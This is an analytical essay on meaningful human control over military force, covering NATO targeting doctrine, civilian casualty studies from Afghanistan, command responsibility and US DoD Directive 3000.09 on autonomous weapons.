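Military writers also divide control by what it is meant to guarantee, a distinction Heather Roff explains in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. *Positive control* is the assurance that a force will carry out authoritative instructions, which might depend on a reliable radio link to a missile crew. *Negative control* is the prevention of unauthorised use, for example by a lock that opens only with a code. The two can conflict, because a lock that is hard to open may also delay a launch that the commander has ordered.

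Airspace managers use "positive control" in a different sense, which causes some confusion. They mean that a control agency identifies aircraft electronically and regulates their movement. The alternative is *procedural control*, which relies on orders and procedures agreed beforehand. Artillery might fire only below a certain height, for example, while aircraft stay above it. Nobody needs to watch the two in real time, so this can still work if radar and radio fail. But it works only if everyone has the current rules and follows them.

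Armed forces have governed weapons that search for targets on their own in much the same way. CNAS describes CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that sat anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, but ignored surface ships. Friendly submarines would have known where the minefields were and stayed away, and there were no civilian objects at that depth. Nobody had to supervise the mine because its makers and users had excluded almost everything it might hit by mistake.

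That was much harder on land. LOCAAS, a small American loitering weapon, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. Tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially when it searched a larger area or for longer. Setting rules in advance gives people control over a weapon only to the extent that they can foresee what it will encounter.

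### Rules of engagement and the chain of authority

Rules of engagement are a commander's directives on when, where and against whom a unit may use force. Military lawyers review American rules for consistency with the law of armed conflict, and commanders can make them stricter than the law requires. NATO groups rules of engagement with a table of weapon release authority, which shows who may approve the use of which weapon, and guidance on estimating damage to civilians and their property. Together, these let a general influence a strike without seeing it. For example, a pilot might be allowed to attack a tank in open country but need a senior officer's approval to attack the same tank in a village.

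NATO's member states keep full command of their own forces and transfer limited authority over them to the alliance's supreme commander, under conditions such as function, time and place. The supreme commander delegates some of that authority to subordinates, who may delegate further. Nobody can delegate more authority than they received, and whoever delegated it can change the terms.

American doctrine groups a commander's powers into standard packages. *Operational control* allows a commander to organise forces, assign tasks and set objectives, while *tactical control* covers only the detailed direction of movements for a particular mission or task. The "mission commander" of a large formation of aircraft leads it on the authority of the air component commander, who remains responsible. Despite the title, the mission commander does not command the units in the formation.

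The Air Force warns that subordinates with too little authority may exceed it, and that those with too much may produce "chaotic, uncoordinated operations". According to a footnote in its manual, no mechanisms yet exist to prevent people from misinterpreting their delegated authority. The manual recommends clear written orders, regular reviews and briefings in which subordinates explain the order back.

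The question matters more now because the Air Force wants to delegate more. It has long run air campaigns from a central operations centre, which an enemy could destroy or cut off. It still prefers central control, but its 2025 doctrine prepares commanders at lower levels to plan and run operations themselves. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) also argues for sharing information closely while keeping decision authority decentralised. As this happens, people near the fighting will make more of the choices that once belonged to a central staff, sometimes shortly before a strike.

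Lawyers have extended the idea of delegation to machines. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson compare an autonomous system with a platoon of Marines. The Marines choose how to carry out their mission within their commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement. A self-driving car also chooses how to reach its destination within limits that people have set. They argue that both are subject to command and control, and that autonomous weapons are too.

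The comparison holds for limits but is weaker for intent. According to the US military dictionary they quote, a statement of intent should help subordinates achieve the commander's aim even when the operation "does not unfold as planned". A platoon leader who finds a school where the map showed a warehouse can work out that the commander would not want the attack. A weapon will stop only if somebody foresaw that kind of case or its software can recognise it.

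### Forty targets and twelve sorties

In this invented example, an enemy armoured brigade is approaching a river, and a headquarters wants to cut off its fuel and ammunition. Staff and units have nominated 40 targets. The air component has 12 sorties, each one flight by one aircraft. The area contains a hospital, and a friendly battalion will move through it on the morning of the strikes.

| Time before the strikes | Function and product | What happens | Targets left |
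|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | Planning: operation plan | The staff drops 8 targets that do not affect the brigade's supplies, including a bridge that friendly troops will need | 32 |
| Two days | Direction: operation order and rules of engagement | Strikes inside a town need the senior commander's approval, and the commander refuses all 4 | 28 |
| Two days | Deconfliction: no-strike list | One "barracks" turns out to be the hospital, and 2 other targets are too close to it for the available bombs | 25 |
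| One day | Prioritisation: prioritised target list | The top 10 targets use all 12 sorties, because 2 of them need two aircraft each | 10 |
| Eighteen hours | Synchronisation: air tasking order | An air defence radar comes first and the fuel and ammunition depots ten minutes later | 10 |
| Six hours | Deconfliction: airspace plan and unit boundaries | The battalion will now move early and pass beside one target, so its single sortie goes to the next target on the list, well away from the route | 10 |

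The crews take off with ten targets, each with a time and a weapon. The other thirty of the original forty will not be struck that morning, and no pilot has had a say in that. The pilots can still reduce the number of strikes, for example by holding fire if they see a bus beside a fuel depot. But they cannot add any of the thirty unless their orders allow them to look for other targets, and they cannot change what the strikes are for.

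Early decisions can also lock in mistakes. If nobody had compared the "barracks" with the no-strike list, it might have ranked high enough to be assigned an aircraft. The pilot would then have arrived before dawn and found a large building at the expected coordinates. Doctrine partly determines how much the crew must check for itself. Italy recorded a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting manual, stating that positive identification during the mission phase is always required only for "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that arise too late for the normal process.

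The pilot has more left to decide than a count of targets suggests. The staff removed thirty targets and the pilot may remove only one, but that one decision could determine whether everyone on the bus lives. The pilot also decides based on what is happening at that moment, while the staff relied on information that was hours or days old. This example is a deliberate strike on fixed objects. When a patrol comes under fire and calls for air support, there is much less time for lists and tasking orders, so more depends on the people on the spot and the rules they have been given.

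### Where the definition stops

Doctrine describes how commanders govern their own forces. A commander could control them perfectly and still commit a crime. For example, a staff could carry out all five functions in planning an attack on a crowded market, ranking the stalls as targets, timing the aircraft and keeping them clear of friendly troops. NATO tells its commanders to respect legal limits, but those limits come from the law rather than from the meaning of "control".

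Some NATO members have insisted on the difference. Germany recorded that an entity may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons, so attacking it does not always break the law. Belgium objected to a diagram in a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* and pointed out that the law of armed conflict still applies when troops act in self-defence.

Doctrine also does not settle how much control is enough. Madison and colleagues compared current Army practice with a published list of features of meaningful human control, such as understanding the system, monitoring it and defining rules of engagement. They concluded that commanders have "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control. Briefings, exercises and legal reviews match the features on the list, but that does not show that there is enough of each feature. The researchers themselves give Goose Green, Nasiriyah and Kunduz as examples of these practices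 failing. The Army itself rejects the idea of complete control, saying that machines, calculations and processes cannot control war precisely.

Roff would say that doctrine at least addresses the right subject, since she argues that meaningful human control has always been about the processes and rules by which people manage force, rather than a hand on the weapon. But she identifies the limits of permissible delegation as the real point of dispute, and instructions on how to delegate do not set those limits. In addition to setting out a command and control process, the Air Force tells commanders and operators in its guidance on working with machines to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", especially in decisions about the use of force.

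## The argument that control lies in the targeting process

Military manuals set out how commanders should divide decisions about force among themselves and their staffs. Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, studied how they do so in practice. For research commissioned by the Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs, she attended targeting courses and conferences, took part in wargames, observed exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, weapons specialists, legal advisers and commanders. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) concluded that the debate on autonomous weapons had concentrated on too late a stage, the use of the weapon, which is only one part of the targeting process.

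Ekelhof's access is the main strength of this work, because the manuals leave out a good deal that outsiders rarely see. But the interviewees are anonymous, the Dutch defence ministry cleared the information for release, and people who run a process may describe it as tidier than it is. Still, she reports some unflattering things, including how quickly NATO has run out of targets.

### The six phases of the targeting cycle

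The targeting cycle starts after the North Atlantic Council makes the political decision that NATO will intervene. The Council then sets the overall objectives, which are often vague, and approves "target sets", broad categories such as air defences or military supplies. These pass down to the joint force commander, who runs the campaign.

*Phase 1: the commander's intent, objectives and guidance.* The joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives, then works with the commanders of the air, land, maritime and special operations components to break these down into specific tasks. The guidance includes restrictions on collateral damage, the unintended harm an attack does to civilians and their property. Staff should be able to trace every later target back to one of the objectives. US Air Force doctrine warns that the work can decline into "blind target servicing"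 if staff lose sight of the objectives.

*Phase 2: target development.* This is one of the longest phases, and Ekelhof divides it into five steps:

- *Analysis.* Specialists study a whole enemy system, such as its air defences, to learn how the parts depend on one another and where damage would serve the commander's objectives. This can take many months. Someone who picks the wrong point in an oil refinery may start a fire that endangers the people nearby and ruins the plant for good.
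- *Vetting.* Staff check that the intelligence is correct and that the target really does for the enemy what the analysts think it does.
- *Validation.* Staff ask whether an attack would fit the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, whether the target is politically or culturally sensitive, and what would happen if they left it alone. They also deconflict it with other operations.
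- *Nomination.* The components put validated targets forward for a joint target list. A place on this list does not yet mean that anyone will attack.
- *Prioritisation.* A working group reviews the targets and presents them to a board of legal, political and other advisers, with representatives of the components and the member states. The commander then approves, rejects or suspends each one.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would have the desired effect on each target. They also estimate the collateral damage, and the commander uses the estimate to judge whether the attack would be proportionate.

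In phase 4, the joint force commander gives final approval, assigns each target to a component, and passes on any restrictions from the earlier phases.

*Phase 5: mission planning and execution.* The assigned unit repeats much of the earlier work in more detail, including the legal precautions. It then carries out the mission in a smaller cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Most of the debate on autonomous weapons is about this phase, which includes the engagement decision.

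In phase 6, assessment, analysts try to establish whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the commander adjusts the objectives in response. After an air strike, analysts may need people on the ground to find out how many civilians it harmed.

The phases overlap, and staff often go back to an earlier one. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. That is one official's estimate, but it suggests that much of the work is done before a pilot takes off. The amount of work in a phase is still a poor measure of how much control people exercise there.

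### A strike on a cloudy night

In a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, which does not represent the organisation's views, Ekelhof described a mission from the pilot's side. It is an illustration drawn mostly from her interviews, which she presents as routine. The pilot of an F-16 must bomb a military compound at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, using bombs that steer themselves by GPS.

Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended mix of weapons and the weather forecast. The package also contains a collateral damage estimate, which is low as long as the crew follows the prescribed precautions.

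| Step | What the pilot does | What others have settled, or the equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Planners have supplied the coordinates |
| Fix | Relies on the aircraft's systems, since cloud hides the target | Staff approved the target before take-off |
| Track | Keeps flying, since the compound does not move | Planners have fixed the compound's position |
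| Target | Loads the coordinates and makes no new legal assessment | Intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have vetted the target, and the low risk to civilians means the pilot need not ask again before striking |
| Engage | Presses the release switch | The computer suggests the moment, and satellite signals guide the bombs |
| Assess | Reports whether the bombs hit, if that is visible | Others must find out later what the strike did |

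The pilot knew what was in the briefing, saw nothing of the compound or the people around it, and decided to press a switch at roughly the moment a computer suggested. The pilot did not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law.

Ekelhof offers two readings of this case. One could argue that the pilot lacked meaningful human control, since Article 36 itself says that pressing a button on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not enough. One could also argue that the pilot had it, because the pilot released a particular weapon against a known target with good reason to expect a lawful result. The second reading matches Horowitz and Scharre's view of the pilot who fires beyond visual range. It is the better reading if the briefing was sound, but in that case the staff's work made the pilot's control meaningful.

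Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues from military practice that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do. She describes the targeting process as *distributed control*, in which many people, sometimes with the help of technology, each control part of an attack at a different stage. She would keep the concept of meaningful human control because it could still mark the threshold of acceptable conduct, but she would ask whether the military organisation as a whole meets that threshold.

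The example suits her argument unusually well. The target is fixed, the weather hides it and few civilians are at risk, so the pilot has little to add. On a clear day, the same pilot might see a school bus at the gate. The example shows that people nowhere near a lawful, ordinary strike can have almost all the control over it, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### Civilian casualties in Afghanistan

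CNA's 2018 study examined the outcomes of American operations in Afghanistan and Iraq to assess whether human control over the engagement decision protects civilians. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which troops targeted civilians they mistook for fighters. This contradicts the common assumption that civilians die mainly because they are near a military target.

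In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. The post had come under attack every day for a week. None of the people wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged between 6 and 17, who had been cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their scarves. The person who fired and the commander who approved the attack had made the same mistake.

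The international force in Afghanistan had tried since 2005 to reduce such incidents, with little success. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate, and the force's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began to consider the risk to civilians more carefully. For example, they placed snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops could rely less on artillery or bombs. Surveillance teams studied the "pattern of life" in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake normal activity for a threat. According to CNA, these changes worked because they moved difficult tasks to an earlier stage and left fewer decisions to people under fire.

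War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* reports that by 2012 the reforms had cut civilian deaths caused by the international force by 69 percent, and that its troops' fatality rate in ground fighting was 7 percent lower that year than in 2006. United Nations figures quoted in The Dupuy Institute's *So What Does My Book Say About Afghanistan?* (2021) show that the share of civilian deaths caused by the forces fighting the insurgents also fell, from 39 percent in 2008 to 25 percent in 2009.

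It is harder to say how much of this was due to better planning. JCOA's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a report from the US Joint Staff's analysis division, notes that reliable counts exist only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, so there is no good baseline. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), another of CNA's main sources, warned that some data were of mixed quality and some did not exist. Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, worked on both, so neither independently confirms the other.

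The reforms also affected the decision to fire. Commanders restricted some air-delivered weapons, and trainers taught "tactical patience", or waiting and looking again when it is safe to do so. Better engagement decisions may therefore deserve some of the credit. The casualty data record failures of this last check but few of its successes, because when a soldier looks again and holds fire, nobody is hurt and there is no incident to count.

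CNA found stronger evidence in Afghanistan, where drones caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras and low-damage weapons. Analysts blamed complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. People made the engagement decision in both cases, so human involvement at that point cannot explain the difference. Mission type might explain some of it, and CNA limits the finding to that period and setting.

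CNA therefore proposed treating human control as a set of functions spread across the targeting cycle. It took its list from a 2007 US Air Force manual, which names the five functions used in this account, plus integration. CNA still included the engagement decision among the things to control. It compared its approach to a safety net, in which earlier safeguards catch some of the mistakes that people would otherwise make at the end.

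### Lawful use and the point of no return

In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Mark Roorda (2015) had already made a legal argument from the same six phases. He argued that the law leaves it to people to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the United States and the ICRC also hold, and that the targeting cycle gives people several occasions to make these assessments. He was responding to critics of autonomous weapons, who often ask whether a machine could make them.

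In phase 2, if several targets offer a similar military advantage, planners must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. In phase 3, they reject any weapon they cannot expect to use lawfully against that target. In phase 4, the commander can impose tighter limits on a unit that might not manage the risk well. A weapon that searches for its own targets would go through the same steps, and planners might accept it for use in a desert but reject it for a town.

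Roorda emphasises what he calls the central decision, after which nobody can influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer possible, and for a platform that searches for tanks by itself, it comes at launch. Whoever makes this decision needs to know the current situation, how it may change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If that person is not convinced that the effects will be lawful, the attack must be postponed or cancelled. Planners can then limit the attack to a smaller area, a shorter period or a narrower type of target, or collect more intelligence.

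Roorda's account spreads control less widely across the targeting process than Ekelhof's does. Earlier phases inform the central decision, but someone still has to make it, and must know enough to take responsibility for the result. Roorda does not set a maximum interval between that decision and the strike, and shortening the interval is only one of his options.

### The premises of the argument

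Together, these works support the argument that most of the decisions that determine who will be harmed come before anyone releases a weapon, and that the person who releases it often cannot check them. A rule governing weapon release therefore misses most of the control that people have over force.

The first premise is well supported for planned strikes, and an episode from Afghanistan illustrates the second. According to a participant's account in War on the Rocks, US forces in one district hunted a local elder, a famous commander from the war against the Soviet Union, because a personal rival had given them false information. The elder, who had at first strongly supported the American presence, fought back and began a deadly insurrection. A soldier who identified him correctly just before firing would still have shot the wrong man, because the mistake was in the reason for hunting him.

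The conclusion follows if the rule covers only the decision to fire. The main proposals for meaningful human control require more, so the argument counts mostly against a cruder version of them. Even a rule limited to the decision to fire can be worth having if nothing else covers that decision. The argument is a good reason to add duties at the earlier stages. To justify dropping the last check, its supporters would also need to show that the earlier decisions will still be right when the weapon strikes.

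### Changes at the target

That premise is often false. Ekelhof herself gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later, they may have moved out and local people moved back in. Staff who approved the target on good evidence would then be sending a weapon against civilians.

Defenders of the broad view can reply that the targeting cycle continues after approval. As Ekelhof describes the process, intelligence staff are supposed to keep updating what they know, the unit that carries out the attack must still take precautions, and commanders can refuse to approve a strike too far in advance. But this reply makes the last look at the target part of the process, which is a reason to keep it wherever the target may change.

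When a weapon searches for targets for hours without a radio link, nobody can check the target again just before the strike. Human control then depends entirely on the limits set at launch, which can do little to protect a building whose occupiers change every week.

### When there is little time

Dynamic targeting fits the same steps into less time because the targets appear late. The pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. Controllers then give the pilot only the information needed for an effective attack, and the pilot may not know what the target is or why it matters. In such cases, the earlier checks are less thorough, and the pilot is no better able to compensate for that.

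Ekelhof answers that much of the planning still applies. The campaign's objectives, the law, the rules of engagement and national restrictions all bind the crew, although the pilot's share of the legal work may be quite different. The 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests that the lost time matters. JCOA cites an independent assessment by Human Rights Watch, which judged pre-planned American attacks relatively effective at limiting civilian casualties and was mainly concerned about urgent strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities. This is evidence that the full process protects people, but also that armed forces cannot count on it when they must strike quickly.

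Self-defence is an even harder case for the broad view. Ekelhof leaves it out of her analysis because troops under attack do not go through an elaborate targeting process. Yet the Kunar attack was carried out in self-defence, and CNA notes that US forces in the early years in Afghanistan tended to rely on self-defence when they used force. Some of the harm in CNA's study therefore happened outside the cycle that Ekelhof describes. Planning still contributed to that harm, since someone chose where to put the observation post and what to tell the soldiers about the neighbours, but this was planning in a looser sense than a six-phase process with a board and a target list.

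### Forces without the staff

The cycle needs analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and time, and many armed forces have few of these. Even NATO is short of them. Ekelhof reports that NATO members overestimated their capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, and that a force in this position can run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. This is partly because analysing another country's target system takes months and is politically awkward while the two countries are at peace. The shortage is one reason armed forces want AI to help find and recommend targets.

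A small army or an armed group may have one commander who does all the targeting work in an afternoon. A treaty that located control in the targeting process would rely on a process that such a force does not have, whereas its commander could at least follow a rule about each attack.

The broad view does not strictly depend on NATO's resources. A less wealthy force can also make rules for the earlier stages of targeting, though following them is harder than adopting them. *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) reports that the African Union's force in Somalia also adopted policies restricting certain weapons in populated areas.

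A large staff also doesn't guarantee good results. CNA (2014) examined American strikes in Pakistan and Yemen after the president had issued guidance meant to achieve mission success and reduce civilian casualties, and found that the strikes were not fully meeting these aims. Lewis, whose research underlies much of the case for the broad view, says in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the American process has systemic flaws and that the same patterns keep recurring. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a state was following a rule about its targeting process. Ekelhof needed a ministry's cooperation to see how the process works, and other governments may not offer it.

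### Who answers for the result

Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team was waiting for daylight in Uruzgan province when it received intelligence of a coming attack. A Predator drone crew watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts watching the same video from another site told the crew that there were children. The analysts could not speak to the team on the ground, and the crew generally gave the team more aggressive descriptions than the analysts had given. The team never learned about the children. The vehicles were about 12 kilometres away when helicopter crews attacked them, believing they were an immediate threat. The pilots stopped when they saw people running in the bright colours that Afghan women often wear. There were 23 civilian casualties.

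Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done or known too little to deserve blame for all of it. In Uruzgan the analysts knew the crucial fact but had no means of acting on it, and the people who decided to attack did not know it. Distributed control gives an organisation more chances to catch a mistake, as Ekelhof says, but it also gives each person a reason to think somebody else has caught it. She warns that new technology could shift responsibilities along the chain and leave gaps in accountability unless armed forces think about this first.

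Following the procedure at every step does not guarantee sound judgment. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, stresses the difference between following rules and exercising judgment. A dozen people can each complete their step correctly and together produce a strike that none of them would have approved had they known all the facts.

A rule that puts one person in control at the end carries the opposite risk, that this person takes the blame for failures that others caused. In one of the Patriot cases that Sharkey cites, in Iraq on 2 April 2003, the system mistook a US Navy jet for a ballistic missile. The operator switched the launchers to operate mode, and the system fired a few seconds later, killing the pilot. The operator had not looked at the available tracking information, and an early warning aircraft had already reported the jet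 as friendly. CNA also finds that planners had set up no safe corridors for returning aircraft, that training and doctrine had not stressed watching the wider air picture, and that the battery had not told higher command what it was about to do. The broad view is strongest here because it directs attention to people who had more time and power to prevent the death, though it does not clear the operator of failing to check the tracking information.

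Under the military law doctrine of *command responsibility*, a commander at any level is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates if he or she knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent, report or punish them. Commanders also have a duty to seek out information that is reasonably available. In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes to define meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet these duties. Miller concludes that commanders must be able to understand what an autonomous weapon can and cannot do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

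This makes clear who is responsible for distributed control, and an inspector could test the requirements. But command responsibility begins with a crime by a subordinate. A weapon cannot commit one, and in Uruzgan quite possibly nobody did, since the law limits war crimes to intentional acts and serious negligence. In many-hands cases, each person has often made an honest and modest mistake. A commander who tolerated a bad system of communication might still deserve punishment, but probably only for a separate offence, such as the dereliction of duty that Roff and Moyes mention.

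Miller accepts that a commander is not liable if a well-tested weapon, used within sensible limits, does something nobody could have foreseen, just as no one is liable when a sound GPS-guided bomb goes astray. He thinks this exception can apply only once, because afterwards the failure is foreseeable and the commander must investigate and act. But whether a failure is new depends on how it is described. If a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle one week and an ambulance for one the next, it has either repeated an error or made two different ones, and a commander on trial would have every reason to argue that they were different.

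## Appropriate human judgment in United States policy

Command responsibility applies after someone has committed a crime. The United States also tries to secure human judgment earlier, when engineers design a weapon and officials decide whether to field it, mainly through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. Because the Directive is department policy and not an act of Congress, the department can rewrite it, and the president told it to do so in June 2026.

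### The key sentence

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the press release on the 2023 revision, states the central requirement first. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The words "designed to allow" require the people who build and buy weapons to make human judgment possible, but do not require anyone to exercise it. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons have a separate duty to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

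The Directive therefore does not require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Just Security interprets the Directive as not currently authorising the deployment of any fully autonomous offensive weapon. Both can be right, because a weapon that the policy permits may still need an approval that nobody has given. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons.

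The phrase *commanders and operators* does not specify how the two divide the work. A commander may make most of the judgments by choosing the area, time and type of target, leaving the operator only to launch the weapon and check that it works. Or the commander may give a loose order and leave the hard choices to the operator. The sentence does not mention the intelligence analysts, planners and lawyers who do much of the work in Ekelhof's account of targeting, and covers them only as people who help a commander decide.

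*Appropriate levels* is the most elastic part, and the Directive has no scale for determining which level is appropriate. Suppose a navy wants a missile that can search a strait for enemy patrol boats for up to two hours. Nobody has to see each boat before the missile strikes it, but the commander needs a way to limit the search and must know enough about the missile and the local traffic to judge whether the missile might hit a fishing boat. Two hours may be acceptable in an empty strait but far too long in a crowded one. For a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, a sailor who can switch it off may be enough.

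The Congressional Research Service explains *judgment over the use of force* as human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" the armed forces will employ the weapon, which is broader than manual control of the weapon. Article 36 wanted control over each individual attack, but "the use of force" has no fixed scope and could mean one missile or a whole night of missile strikes.

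### The supporting duties

People cannot judge well if they misunderstand the weapon, so the Directive also sets requirements for training and design. Commanders and operators must have and use training, procedures and doctrine that explain what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". In the strait example, the crew might need to know that the missile's sensor confuses small boats in rough seas.

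Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic settings against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, they must test it again to make sure it has kept its safety features.

A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get input, so it would have to break off. This rule is the closest the Directive comes to the limits that Article 36 and the ICRC want, but it sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for a day does not break the rule, though the search may be unlawful for other reasons.

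Weapons covered by the senior review need two rounds of approval in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the same officials must approve, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes the department's lawyers and testers advises these officials. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which are likely to arise in wartime, when a mistaken approval could do the most harm.

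The Directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided or manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance or systems that are not weapons. This last exclusion has the widest consequences for AI. For example, the Directive does not govern a program that ranks five hundred buildings as targets, though it may govern the missiles that strike the ten an officer picks. The Directive covers some other weapons but exempts them from the senior review, mainly defences that fire at objects under an operator's supervision.

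### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The revision kept the key sentence. The Department of Defense said it updated the directive because the department and the world had changed, and because its own rules require it to reissue directives within certain periods. Some of the new text only reflected a reorganisation. In 2012 a single under secretary was responsible for acquisition, technology and logistics. Congress later split that job in two, which is why different officials now approve development and fielding.

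The revision also made substantive changes. It created the working group and tied weapons that use AI to the department's AI ethical principles and responsible AI strategy, neither of which existed in 2012. The exemption for supervised defences had covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, and the revision extended it to include uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. An armed drone boat could therefore carry an autonomous gun to protect itself from attacking drones without a senior review, as long as an operator supervised the gun.

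The revision left "appropriate" undefined. Congress has since asked mainly for information. A law for the 2024 budget year requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the Directive and explain the reasons. The 2025 law requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 law requires notice of every waiver. None of these laws lets a committee stop a weapon, though members who learn of one could try to cut its funding.

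### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

The United States has explained its choice of words most fully at the Geneva talks. In 2016 its delegation described the standard as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. In its August 2018 working paper, the United States added that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The appropriate level can depend on the weapon, the kind of warfare, and whether the weapon is used on land, at sea or in the air.

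According to that paper, the appropriate level of human judgment can also differ between functions of a single weapon. Adjusting a missile's fins may need no human judgment, choosing which of two tanks to strike first may need some, and deciding whether to attack the tanks at all while refugees are on the same road may need a great deal. A requirement to control "the weapon" would not distinguish between these tasks.

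The other reason is that more manual control can produce worse results, as the August paper illustrated with the Air Force's system for preventing crashes. A companion paper from March 2018, on the technology's humanitarian benefits, argued that automating the identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage".

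This is well founded for guidance, since a guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to hit the building its crew chose. It is much less certain for selection. CNA's finding that troops in Afghanistan often mistook civilians for fighters could support either side. Software would save lives if it recognised civilians better than tired soldiers do, but if it made the same mistake, the weapon would hit the misidentified civilians more accurately. The March paper shows that automation can help, so a rule against all automation would be a mistake, but the paper does not establish how much human judgment a particular weapon requires.

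### Whether "appropriate" has a floor

If the standard of "appropriate" human judgment adapts to every situation, it may require almost nothing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress for a "statutory floor on human involvement in lethal engagement decisions". The paper accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data, making command decisions quickly and fighting without a radio link. But it argues that in these same conditions current AI models are most dangerously fragile, operators are most prone to automation bias, and no human fail-safe exists.

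A flexible standard could lead officials to require the least human judgment where mistakes are hardest to catch. They could conclude that little judgment is appropriate when an operator has four seconds to decide, and that none is appropriate after launch when the enemy has jammed the radio.

Defenders of the Directive can reply that other rules already set a minimum level of human judgment. The law of war requires a person to judge distinction and proportionality, so an appropriate level cannot be lower than lawful use demands. The rules on testing, time and area also apply. A uniform minimum would also be hard to set. Requiring a person to approve every target would disable missile defences, while a minimum low enough to allow those defences would do little to protect people in a town.

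A uniform minimum standard is hard to set, but lawmakers could set more than one. They could exempt missile defence and set stricter standards for weapons that search for vehicles or people, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed. The legal minimum is a better answer, but lawyers disagree about where it lies. For example, the ICRC and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disagree about weapons that might mistake civilian vehicles for tanks.

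The officials who decide whether a weapon allows an appropriate level of human judgment work for the department that wants it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the Directive to specific weapons. A panel of senior officials may well be strict, and requiring three of them to agree is a real safeguard. But people outside the department cannot check the panel's decisions, so in practice the public has to trust it.

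### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that on 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt a new policy requiring its suppliers to accept that the armed forces may deploy their AI models for "any lawful use". Liang thought the order implied that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints on military AI.

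The order is relevant to human judgment because the Directive is policy rather than law. Neither US law nor US policy bans autonomous weapons in general, so a contract that allows any lawful use allows a supplier's model to be used in one. The Directive would still apply to that weapon, but only as long as the department keeps the Directive in force.

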